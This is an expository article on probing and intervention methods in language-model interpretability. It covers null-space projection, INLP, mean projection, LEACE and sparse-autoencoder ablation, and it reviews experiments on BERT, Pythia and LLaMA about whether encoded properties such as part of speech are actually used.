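# Null-Space and Sparse-Dictionary Tests of Whether Language Models Use the Information They Encode

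## What it means for a model to encode information and to use it

Probing tests what information a neural network holds in its internal states. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the vectors of numbers it computes internally, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input from those vectors, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain enough information to recover the property. The classifier's accuracy does not show, however, whether the network relies on the property to produce its output. Two families of methods are meant to test this by changing the vectors and letting the network continue its computation. Null-space methods delete the directions along which a property shows up. Sparse-dictionary methods split each vector into many candidate features and switch some of them off.

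### Activations, probes and two definitions

Most of the networks are language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at each layer, called the token's activation or hidden state. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in several early experiments, each vector has 512 entries.

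Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k=1…ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k)

Here h_0 is the vector representing the input token, Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and MLP_k is the output of its feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. This running sum is the residual stream. Every block reads from it and adds to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays there, whether or not later blocks respond to it, until one of them cancels it.

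A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. For an activation vector h, it computes one score per class, Wh + b, and predicts the class with the highest score. A yes-or-no property needs only a single weight vector w, and the sign of w·h + b determines the prediction. The vector w is then a direction in activation space along which the two classes separate.

A property is **encoded** (or decodable) in an activation if a specified type of classifier can predict it from the activation better than chance. A model **uses** the property for a task if changing only how the activation represents the property would change the model's output on that task.

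The phrase "of a stated kind" matters because without a limit on the classifier, almost everything about the input counts as encoded. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost nothing of the input. The condition "and nothing else" makes it hard to establish use, since real edits nearly always disturb something besides their target.

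Encoding does not imply use, because the experimenter fits the probe after the model has finished training, without reference to the weights in its later layers that determine what its output depends on. This remains true under stricter definitions of encoding. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, counts an answer as encoded only if a linear readout recovers it, the same readout gives the opposite answer on a minimally changed counterfactual question, and sham and random-direction controls stay at chance. The model's own yes-or-no answers match the evidence much less often than these readouts do.

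### Meaningless labels and unneeded properties

Hewitt and Liang put a number on the worry about powerful probes. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, and with part-of-speech tagging over 45 tags. Next to the real task they set a control task: for each distinct word in the vocabulary they drew one tag at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. A probe can get such labels right only by memorising them word by word. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8. The hidden layer had bought a tenth of a point on grammar and more than twenty points on noise. (Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity". In work on interventions the word means something else, namely how little an edit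 disturbs other properties, and that is its meaning from here on.)

For comparison, they ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, which had learned nothing about context. A linear probe on the output still reached 96.3 percent accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks look nothing like language. Its example was "love", which is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best possible solver only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that representations cannot contain random labels, after its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags although another of its experiments had pointed to a very selective probe. This doubt is reasonable because each random tag is a fixed function of the word, so any activation that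 preserves the word's identity also determines the tag. A high control score therefore reflects both how easily a probe can tell words apart in the activations and how large a lookup table it can store, neither of which bears on what the model does with part of speech.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied properties that a network had no need to learn. They used older networks, some built on summed word vectors and some on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of such pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. Tense never varies in this data, so it cannot help a network choose the answer. They trained one network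 on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense on separate sentences. For one LSTM variant, the probe scored 82.8 percent after the past-tense training and 82.9 percent after ordinary training, with chance at 50. Results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above chance and still nearly equal. A last experiment replaced natural language with strings of a's and b's. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could identify the strings containing a "c" well above chance. Networks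 with smaller hidden states kept less of this information, which the task did not require.

Ravichander and colleagues sorted their sentences with a parser whose tense labels agreed with the benchmark's own labels about 89 percent of the time, so tense was not perfectly constant. The string experiment avoids this problem because it used synthetic data. Ravichander and colleagues' probe was also nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 200 units. More fundamentally, showing that these networks did not *need* tense does not show that they ignored it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still answer differently when given a present-tense one, and nobody tested this by changing the representation of tense and observing the output. The experiments do show that probe accuracy barely differs between a network whose training task might reward a property and one whose task cannot.

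Researchers still debate what structure recovered from a model's activations shows about what the model can do, although newer models have replaced the ones that started the debate. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the same question has resurfaced around sparse autoencoders.

### Deleting a direction

If a model uses a property for a task, taking the property away should make the model worse at the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this premise into a procedure, with the probe itself pointing to what has to go. Let h be an activation and u a vector of length one. The coordinate of h along u is h·u, and the edit subtracts exactly that much of u:

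h′ = h − (h·u)u

Since u·u = 1, the new coordinate along u is h·u − h·u = 0, and the components perpendicular to u don't change. If u is a linear probe's weight vector w scaled to length one, the probe now gives every input the same score and cannot distinguish them. The vectors x for which w·x = 0 form the probe's null space. The formula moves h to the nearest point in that space, which is why the method is called null-space projection. The experimenter replaces h with h′, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original.

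One projection seldom removes a property completely, because a new probe may find it again along another direction. Iterative null-space projection repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions it uses. A later method, LEACE, computes a single edit after which no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess. Deleting directions also removes other information, so Elazar and colleagues delete an equal number of randomly chosen directions as a control. If the random deletion hurts the model as much as the targeted one, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

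### Splitting an activation into features

A null-space test needs labelled examples of a property before it can start. Sparse-dictionary methods begin without any. Their starting point is a hypothesis called superposition: a model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work as long as only a few features are active at a time. To find the directions, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary. In a common general form its encoder, decoder and loss are

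f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ_i f_i d_i + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The encoder turns the activation h into a long list of numbers f, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder multiplies each number f_i by its dictionary direction d_i and sums the results. The first term in the loss penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most of the f_i to zero on any given input; λ sets the balance between them. The directions are fixed at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the numbers smaller. An SAE feature is one dictionary direction d_i together with the number f_i that measures how strongly it is active.

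Cunningham and colleagues used the transpose of the encoder's weights as the decoder and left out b_dec. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a hard rule, such as keeping only the k largest entries of f. The dictionaries are large; those in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) have 64 times as many features as the activation has entries, or 32,768 features for Pythia-70M.

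The reconstruction is never exact. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. An experimenter who switched off a feature inside the reconstruction and passed on the result would mix the effect of the feature with this much larger damage. The remedy is to keep the error. Marks and colleagues write h = ĥ + ε, where ε is whatever the dictionary misses, and carry ε along unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the same. Ablating a set S of features then amounts to a subtraction from the original activation, the form that Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, give it:

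h′ = h − Σ_{i∈S} f_i d_i

For a small example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in Pythia that is active on apostrophes. Ablating it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, which is what one would expect if the model relies on the feature to complete words such as "let's". (They used a slightly gentler variant, lowering the activation along the feature's direction just until the feature went silent.)

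Null-space projection removes the whole component of h along u on every input, whereas feature ablation subtracts only f_i d_i, and only on inputs where the feature is active. After ablation, the coordinate along d_i is h·d_i − f_i, which is generally not zero because other features that overlap with d_i also contribute to it. A property may therefore remain perfectly readable along d_i after the experimenter ablates that feature.

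### An example with two coordinates

A small example shows the gap between probe accuracy and use. Suppose every activation in a model is (z, z), where z is +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and the rest of the model uses only the second coordinate, so its output is z.

Probes along (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) compute z, 2z and 3z respectively, and all three are always right. Projecting out each direction gives the following results.

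| Direction removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Activation after removal | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | (0, z) | z |
| (1, 1) | 100% | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 100% | (0.4z, −0.2z) | −0.2z |

The unit vector along (1, 1) is u = (1, 1)/√2. The activation h has coordinate h·u = √2·z along u, so its projection onto u is (h·u)u = (z, z). This is the whole activation, so subtracting it leaves the zero vector.

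An experimenter who trained the (1, 0) probe would report that the model does not use number, while one who trained the (1, 1) probe would report that the output depends entirely on it. With the (1, 2) probe, the output changes sign, so a model that chose between "is" and "are" by that sign would get every verb wrong. All three probes are perfectly accurate on the probing data, so there is no basis in that data for choosing among them.

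In the (1, 0) case the removal was incomplete, since a second probe, along (0, 1), still reads number without error. Iterating the projection would find that direction too and reduce the output to zero. Researchers therefore need to check completeness, meaning how fully an intervention removes or changes its target, before they believe a negative result.

Removing a property completely also causes errors when properties are correlated. Suppose the activation is now (z, w), where z is still grammatical number and w is another property, such as whether the noun ends in "s", that agrees with z on 90 percent of nouns. The model still reads only the second coordinate, so it uses spelling and not number. An iterative test for number first finds the direction (1, 0) and deletes it, which doesn't change the output. But a new probe on the remaining coordinate still predicts number with 90 percent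 accuracy, so the test deletes that coordinate too. The output drops to zero, and the experimenter attributes to number an effect that comes from spelling.

A better erasure method would not avoid this problem, because as long as w correlates with z, any edit that removes every linear trace of z must alter the second coordinate. The selective edit, which deletes only the first coordinate, leaves number 90 percent decodable, while the complete edit damages a property the experimenter did not mean to change. A random-direction control would not reveal the problem either, since the deleted direction does matter to the model. To tell the two properties apart, the experimenter needs nouns for which they differ, such as "children" or "bus".

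Correlations like this are normal in language. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of part of speech. Many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may be detecting the word's identity instead. They propose reversing the regression, predicting the activations from several labelled properties at once, to see what each property adds to the prediction beyond the others. This separates correlated properties in describing the activations, but as they acknowledge, the method is observational and cannot show which information the model uses in its computation.

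### Three claims an experiment may support

Reports of intervention experiments often move between three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model *needs* a particular direction, meaning that removing it changes the output on the task more than removing random directions would. Marks and colleagues report a result of this type for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Ablating a few of the features and error terms they had identified was enough to eliminate the model's performance, whereas it took hundreds of individual neurons to do the same. But unchanged performance does not prove that the removed information was unused, as Barez and colleagues warn, because a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour. The (1, 0) probe is an example, where the model uses the property but can do without the direction.

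A different claim is that changing the value along a direction is *enough* to change the output. To test this, the experimenter gives the property another value instead of deleting it, which is called a counterfactual intervention. In the two-coordinate model, replacing h with h − 2(h·u)u reverses the coordinate along u. Doing this along (1, 1) turns (z, z) into (−z, −z) and switches the output between singular and plural, while doing it along (1, 0) gives (−z, z) and doesn't change the output. Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test with SAE features. They took a sentence about Alice and Bob, replaced the values of selected features with those from a sentence that named Vanessa instead of Bob, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. They needed fewer edits to get equally close with SAE features than with principal components, the directions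 of greatest variance.

Editing a coordinate can change a model's output even when that coordinate plays no part in the model's normal operation. Suppose a model's output is the sum of its second and third coordinates, and the third is zero on all ordinary text. Raising or lowering the third coordinate steers the output, but deleting it changes nothing on ordinary text because it is already zero.

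Deletion and steering do not establish the remaining claim, that the direction *stands for* the named property. In the spelling example, the second coordinate was needed for the output, and changing it was enough to change the output, but it did not stand for grammatical number. To say that a model uses part of speech, one has to show that a direction affects the output and that it carries part of speech rather than one of the many properties that correlate with it.

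SAE features pose a further difficulty because the dictionary is not unique. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along a single direction v, in a space of at least three dimensions. It proves that infinitely many top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations, reconstruct these activations perfectly, and that two such SAEs can have active features almost at right angles to each other. The proof builds each dictionary from pairs of directions tilted to either side of v. With a tilt of 60 degrees, the pair is ½v + 0.87u and ½v − 0.87u, where u is at right angles to v, and their sum is v. Ablating the first member leaves ½v − 0.87u, which has half the original signal and a new component along u. This component grows without limit as the tilt approaches 90 degrees. If the output changes after the ablation, the cause may be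 the missing half of v or the added component along u, and the experimenter has to make each change separately and rerun the model to find out which.

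## Removing grammatical information from BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2018, is trained to predict words in a sentence that have been replaced by a mask symbol, using the words on both sides. Knowing a missing word's part of speech should help, since "the" is often followed by a noun and rarely by a verb. Linear probes easily recover part of speech from BERT's activations, so Elazar and colleagues chose BERT to test amnesic probing. They used the smaller standard version, which has twelve layers and activations with 768 entries.

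In their main experiment, they edited the activation after BERT's last layer. In the one remaining step, BERT multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry and predicts the entry with the highest score. They tested two kinds of activation. With masked activations, the mask symbol hides the word, and BERT guesses 57.0 percent of the words correctly. With unmasked activations, the input contains the word itself and BERT only has to reproduce it, which it does 94.1 percent of the time. Probing studies mostly use unmasked activations, and the figures below are for these unless marked otherwise.

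The experiment covered six properties of words. The first two were part-of-speech tags, one from a coarse set of 12 and one from a fine set of 45. The third was the dependency label, one of 41, which gives a word's grammatical relation to another word in the sentence, such as subject or object. The fourth was the named-entity label, one of 19, which marks the names of people, places and the like. The last two were whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

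### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, devised iterative null-space projection (INLP) to strip gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. With k labels, its weights form a matrix W₁ with k rows, and each row is a direction.
2. Build the matrix P₁ that projects onto the null space of W₁, so that W₁P₁h = 0 for every activation h.
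3. Replace every activation h with P₁h, train a new classifier W₂ on the results, and project onto its null space as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the commonest label every time. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the classifier came within one percentage point of this majority rate on held-out data.

Step 2 applies the earlier formula h′ = h − (h·u)u to several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of W, then

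P = I − UUᵀ

and Ph has no component along any row of W. Each later classifier trains on activations that have already lost the earlier directions, so the directions it finds are at right angles to them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the successive projections therefore combine into a single projection, onto the space that every one of the classifiers maps to zero. The experimenter can store that one matrix and apply it to new text.

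In the gender experiment, a linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 percent. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent, because INLP removes only what linear classifiers can find. This limit matters less at BERT's last layer than earlier in the network, because the only remaining step is a matrix multiplication, which is linear.

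### Two controls

For a property with k labels, INLP removes up to k directions in every round. If k is large, this can erase most of an activation's content, whether or not the model uses the property. The random-direction control guards against this, because Elazar and colleagues counted a property as used only if removing its directions did more damage than removing random ones.

In their other control, they restored the true labels by adding a 32-number vector representing the word's correct label to the end of each edited activation. They then widened the output matrix to match and retrained that matrix. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, INLP must have removed something else that the task needed.

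A recovery in accuracy is limited evidence because, as Elazar and colleagues concede, the edit may still have removed unrelated properties that the model can compensate for once it has the label. They also found that attaching labels to *unedited* activations, with the same retraining, raised accuracy by three to four points, so full recovery means reaching about 97 or 98 percent rather than the original 94. They report no run that retrained the output matrix on edited activations without labels, so we can't tell how much of a recovery comes from the labels and how much from the retraining.

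### What the removals cost

Before any removal of information, BERT reproduced 94.1 percent of the words in the collection used for the first three properties below and 94.0 percent of the words in the collection used for the other three. All figures except the counts are percentages.

| Property | Labels | Directions removed | Majority rate | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after targeted removal | After random removal | With labels returned |
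|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 41 | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 19 | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

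Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. The evidence is much stronger for part of speech than for dependency labels. Removing dependency labels meant removing 738 of 768 dimensions, which severely damages the model whichever directions are chosen. It lowered accuracy only about five points more than removing random directions did. Even after the dependency labels were returned, accuracy was more than twenty points below its original level.

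Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could tell with 85.1 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase and with 83.1 percent accuracy whether it ended one, against majority rates below 60 percent. Yet removing this information raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy slightly, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. This is the clearest case in the experiment of a property that BERT encodes but does not use at this point in the network. In the masked version, accuracy fell from 57.7 percent to 56.9 for phrase starts and 56.2 for phrase ends, while random removal left it at 57.5 and 57.3. The removals in that version reduced accuracy most around layers 5 to 7, which fits Elazar and colleagues' suggestion that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

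They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with how much removing a property harms BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) was about 0.085 in size, with a p-value of 0.87. This result depends on how one scores the probe. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but most words are not names, so always guessing "no name" is already right 86.1 percent of the time. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats the majority rate gives a correlation of about 0.77. The number of directions removed tracks the harm even more closely, putting all six properties in the same order. The phrase boundaries still show that removing a decodable property can do no harm, but six cases are too few to support the broader claim that probing results are unrelated to use.

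### Grammar or word identity

A word's identity largely determines its part of speech, just as it determines the labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. To make part of speech undecodable, INLP therefore has to remove some of the information that distinguishes one word from another. In the unmasked setting, BERT's task is to reproduce the word itself, so its accuracy would probably fall even if no step in BERT used part of speech as such.

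Elazar and colleagues have some evidence against this reading from the masked setting, where BERT must infer the word from context. After they removed coarse part of speech, accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent, while accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3 to 16.6 percent and on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 percent. BERT often predicted a word of the wrong category, such as "rotate" for "and", "say" for "of" and "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. Damage to arbitrary information about words would not obviously produce this pattern.

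In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues also applied INLP to Hewitt and Liang's random word tags. In the masked setting, this did more damage than removing random directions but less than removing the real properties. They consider it an unsuitable control because removing the tags also removes word identity, which any language model needs. But a control here should account for the loss of word identity. The result suggests that part, but not all, of the damage attributed to removing grammar comes from making groups of words harder to tell apart.

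### Later layers rebuild what an edit removes

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers of BERT. After each removal, they trained new probes on all the later layers to see whether the property had come back. They did this for four properties but left out dependency labels and fine part of speech, because removing either one means deleting too many dimensions.

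In unmasked activations, probes could largely recover coarse part of speech in later layers after it was removed from an early one. Their accuracy was only 5.7 to 12.7 points below its usual level after removal from any of the first seven layers, but 16.6 to 46.4 points below after removal from a layer in the second part of the network. Masked activations showed the reverse trend. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 percent accuracy, not far above the majority rate of 31.8 percent.

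The edit acts on the whole residual stream, so later layers have no unedited copy of the activation and must rebuild the property from information that the linear edit left behind. For an unmasked word, one likely source is the word's identity, much of which survives the removal. A feed-forward block can work out the word's usual tag from it. For a masked word, the identity is unavailable, and the activations of neighbouring words have lost their part-of-speech information too. This would explain the opposite trends, though Elazar and colleagues offer no explanation and call for further research.

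Recovery makes it hard to tell where a model uses a property. In the unmasked version, removing coarse part of speech reduced word accuracy most at layer 11, by 41.0 points. Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that the upper layers matter most for part of speech, contrary to earlier work that had placed it in the lower ones. But the model has nine layers left to repair an edit at layer 3 and only one after an edit at layer 11, so the small effect of early removal may reflect this repair. In the masked version, where recovery from early edits was poor, the largest losses came around layer 3 and at layer 12.

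Erased information also reappears in an astronomy model when a newer erasure method, LEACE, is used. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from images and brightness measurements. They used LEACE to erase the galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first of twelve blocks. A linear probe explained 90.3 percent of the variance in spatial extent before the edit and none afterwards. After the next block's attention step, a new probe explained 90.9 percent, compared with 91.2 percent in the unedited model.

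Spatial extent was thus almost as decodable as before, but the rebuilt information did not fully replace what the edit had removed. At the end of the network, the share of redshift variance that a probe could explain fell from 91.8 to 86.5 percent, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only about one point. An experimenter who looked only at the new probe would have concluded that the edit had failed and missed its effect on redshift.

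### Replacing many projections with one

INLP needs many rounds partly because of how its classifier chooses a direction. The usual classifier, a support vector machine, looks for the widest gap between two classes, and only the points near the boundary affect its choice. After the projection, the points in the interior may still be easy to separate. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed using all the points. Their method, mean projection, takes the average activation of each class, μ₊ and μ₋, and deletes the direction that joins them:

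w = μ₊ − μ₋

After this edit the two classes have the same average. A linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at the class average, so no linear classifier can score one class higher than the other on average. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear erasure is achieved if and only if the class averages are equal. For n classes, n − 1 directions are enough. The method's weakness is that a few extreme points can pull an average away from most of its class.

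On the word vectors from the original gender experiment, a single mean projection reduced a two-way linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, a level INLP reached after 14 rounds. The full 35 rounds of INLP also raised the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection followed by 34 *random* projections raised it almost as much, to 0.478 on average, so the gain was weak evidence of a benefit from removing gender. INLP's late rounds had much the same effect as random deletions, which in amnesic probing add damage unrelated to the property being removed.

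### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for dependency labels and both part-of-speech tag sets, using INLP, mean projection and LEACE. For mean projection, they removed one direction per label, from the average of all other labels to the average of that label. This removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, while their INLP runs removed 779, 765 and 240. All three methods reduced the accuracy of linear probes to near or below the majority rate.

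The table shows BERT's accuracy on unmasked words, in percent, after targeted removal and after removal of the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal is 94.1.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, re-run | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
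| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the re-run, INLP failed the random control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. It passed only for coarse part of speech. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three properties, and again on masked words. INLP's result for fine part of speech differs from the original, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to chance factors in its training that made it run for more rounds.

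The way they counted directions explains at least part of INLP's failure. An activation has only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions almost certainly cover all of them, and deleting them leaves nothing. BERT then predicts the same word every time, which would account for the 4.7 percent. (Elazar and colleagues got the identical figure, 4.67, in a masked run where 820 directions had removed everything.) INLP's own 779 directions overlapped heavily. By Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' measurements, deleting them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data by 629, from 739 to 110. These measurements are rough, since one of them shows the number rising by 17 after a projection, which is impossible in exact arithmetic, but the random deletion clearly removed more. A control with 629 random directions might have given the opposite result, since deleting 585 had left accuracy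 at 56.5 percent in the original experiment.

Even with a matched control, INLP would still be a poor test of use, because it destroys some 85 percent of the dimensions in the data, while such a test should change one property and nothing else. The control that returns the labels also supports the newer methods. With dependency labels returned, accuracy reached 87.1 percent after INLP, 96.8 after mean projection and 96.6 after LEACE. However, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to remove a component of the prediction step for this test, and accuracy before retraining was close to zero for every method, so it is again unclear how much of the final accuracy came from retraining.

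The random control is easy for the newer methods to pass. Forty-one random directions out of 768 carry little of the information BERT uses, and deleting them lowers the score by less than half a point. Deleting almost any 41 directions chosen for their connection to words would do more harm. A stricter test would fit the same eraser to meaningless labels, as Elazar and colleagues did with INLP in their appendix and Zhang and colleagues did with LEACE.

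### How much does a property matter?

With both mean projection and LEACE, removing dependency labels does more damage than removing random directions. Accuracy falls by 14.6 points with mean projection, to 79.5 percent, and by 7.3 points with LEACE, to 86.8 percent. Removing coarse part of speech lowers accuracy by 7.3 points with mean projection and 3.9 with LEACE, and removing fine part of speech lowers it by 28.7 and 23.2 points, respectively.

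Mean projection and LEACE remove the same information. Both delete exactly the directions along which the class averages differ. Mean projection sets the deleted coordinates to zero, whereas LEACE replaces them with the best linear estimate from the remaining coordinates. Because that estimate adds no information to the remaining coordinates, one can compute either edited activation from the other, and a newly trained linear classifier could do equally well on both.

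Suppose an activation is (z + n, n), where z is +1 or −1 and stands for the property, and n is an unrelated quantity that averages zero. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection turns the activation into (0, n), whereas LEACE turns it into (n, n). If the model's output is the first coordinate, mean projection removes both z and n from the output, while LEACE removes only z. After mean projection, n is still present in the second coordinate, but the output doesn't depend on that coordinate.

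The re-run fits this account. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues returned the labels and retrained the output matrix, accuracies after mean projection and LEACE differed by less than 0.2 points for each of the three properties. The seven-point gap for dependency labels appears only with BERT's original output matrix, which relies on information being in particular places.

LEACE gives the right answer in the example, and Belrose and colleagues likewise treat the larger effect of a cruder eraser as an overestimate. But LEACE's smaller figure is not necessarily the true size of the effect. LEACE makes the smallest edit, on average, that achieves linear erasure, but it still removes whatever correlates with the property, such as spelling in the earlier two-coordinate example.

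How much accuracy BERT loses when dependency labels are removed depends on the erasure method, so any figure for the loss must be given with the method used. The loss was 87 points with INLP in the original experiment, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The ranking of the properties can also change. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy more than removing fine part of speech in the original INLP experiment, but much less than removing fine part of speech with both newer methods. The newer result is more credible because the two removals involve nearly the same number of directions (41 and 45) and the ranking also holds on masked words. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties because INLP removes such different amounts for each.

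Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the tests on named entities or phrase boundaries. The original data was unavailable, and they argued that the newer methods were unlikely to give new insights where INLP had shown no clear effect. For named entities, this understates the original result, in which targeted removal lowered performance by about nine points more than random removal. For phrase boundaries, the argument is reasonable, because if INLP could delete 36 directions without harm, a smaller edit would probably do no harm either. But phrase boundaries are the best example of a property that BERT encodes without using, and the evidence for this still comes from the original INLP experiment. Nobody has used the newer methods to check the small losses that appeared when the words were masked.

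## Removing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA and Pythia

If an experimenter deletes a property from one layer of a network, later layers can often rebuild it, as they did in BERT and in the astronomy model that Zhang and colleagues studied. One remedy is to delete the property again at every layer. INLP damages the model too much for this, and after edits at several layers the model produces gibberish. Belrose and colleagues developed LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which makes repeated erasure practical. They used it to remove part of speech from every layer of Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, two families of models that predict the next token from the tokens before it.

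### When no linear classifier can do better than guessing

Let h be an activation and z its label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts z from h with a lower average loss than the best constant guess.
- All classes have the same average activation.
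- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every coordinate of z.

The loss can be any penalty L that is convex in the classifier's scores, such as the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimise. Convexity means that the penalty for an average score is never higher than the average of the penalties. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives a short proof that equal averages are enough. Take any linear classifier with scores Wh + b, and let μ_i be the average activation of class i. Within that class,

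E[L(Wh + b, i)] ≥ L(Wμ_i + b, i)

because the average score of a linear classifier is its score at the average activation. If every μ_i equals the same μ, the right-hand side is the loss from guessing Wμ + b for every input. So for any linear classifier, some constant guess does at least as well.

The converse is easiest to see with two classes, where z is 0 or 1 and a share p of the activations belongs to class 1. The best constant guess gives class 1 the probability p. At that guess, where the weights are zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − z)h] = −Cov(h, z). If the covariance is not zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear classifier.

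The theorem concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class has activations of +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, and the other has the same values with the signs reversed. Both classes average zero, yet the sign of the activation identifies the class 90 percent of the time. A probe trained with cross-entropy will not learn this rule, because the rule's rare mistakes are so far on the wrong side that a weight of zero gives a lower loss.

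### The smallest edit that equalises the averages

Many linear edits make the class averages equal. Let C be the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. A linear map achieves erasure exactly when it sends every column of C to zero, and LEACE is the map that does this while moving the activations least, measured by average squared distance. With μ for the average activation and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula is

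r(h) = h − Σ^{1/2} Q Σ^{−1/2} (h − μ)

where Q projects onto the directions spanned by Σ^{−1/2}C. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

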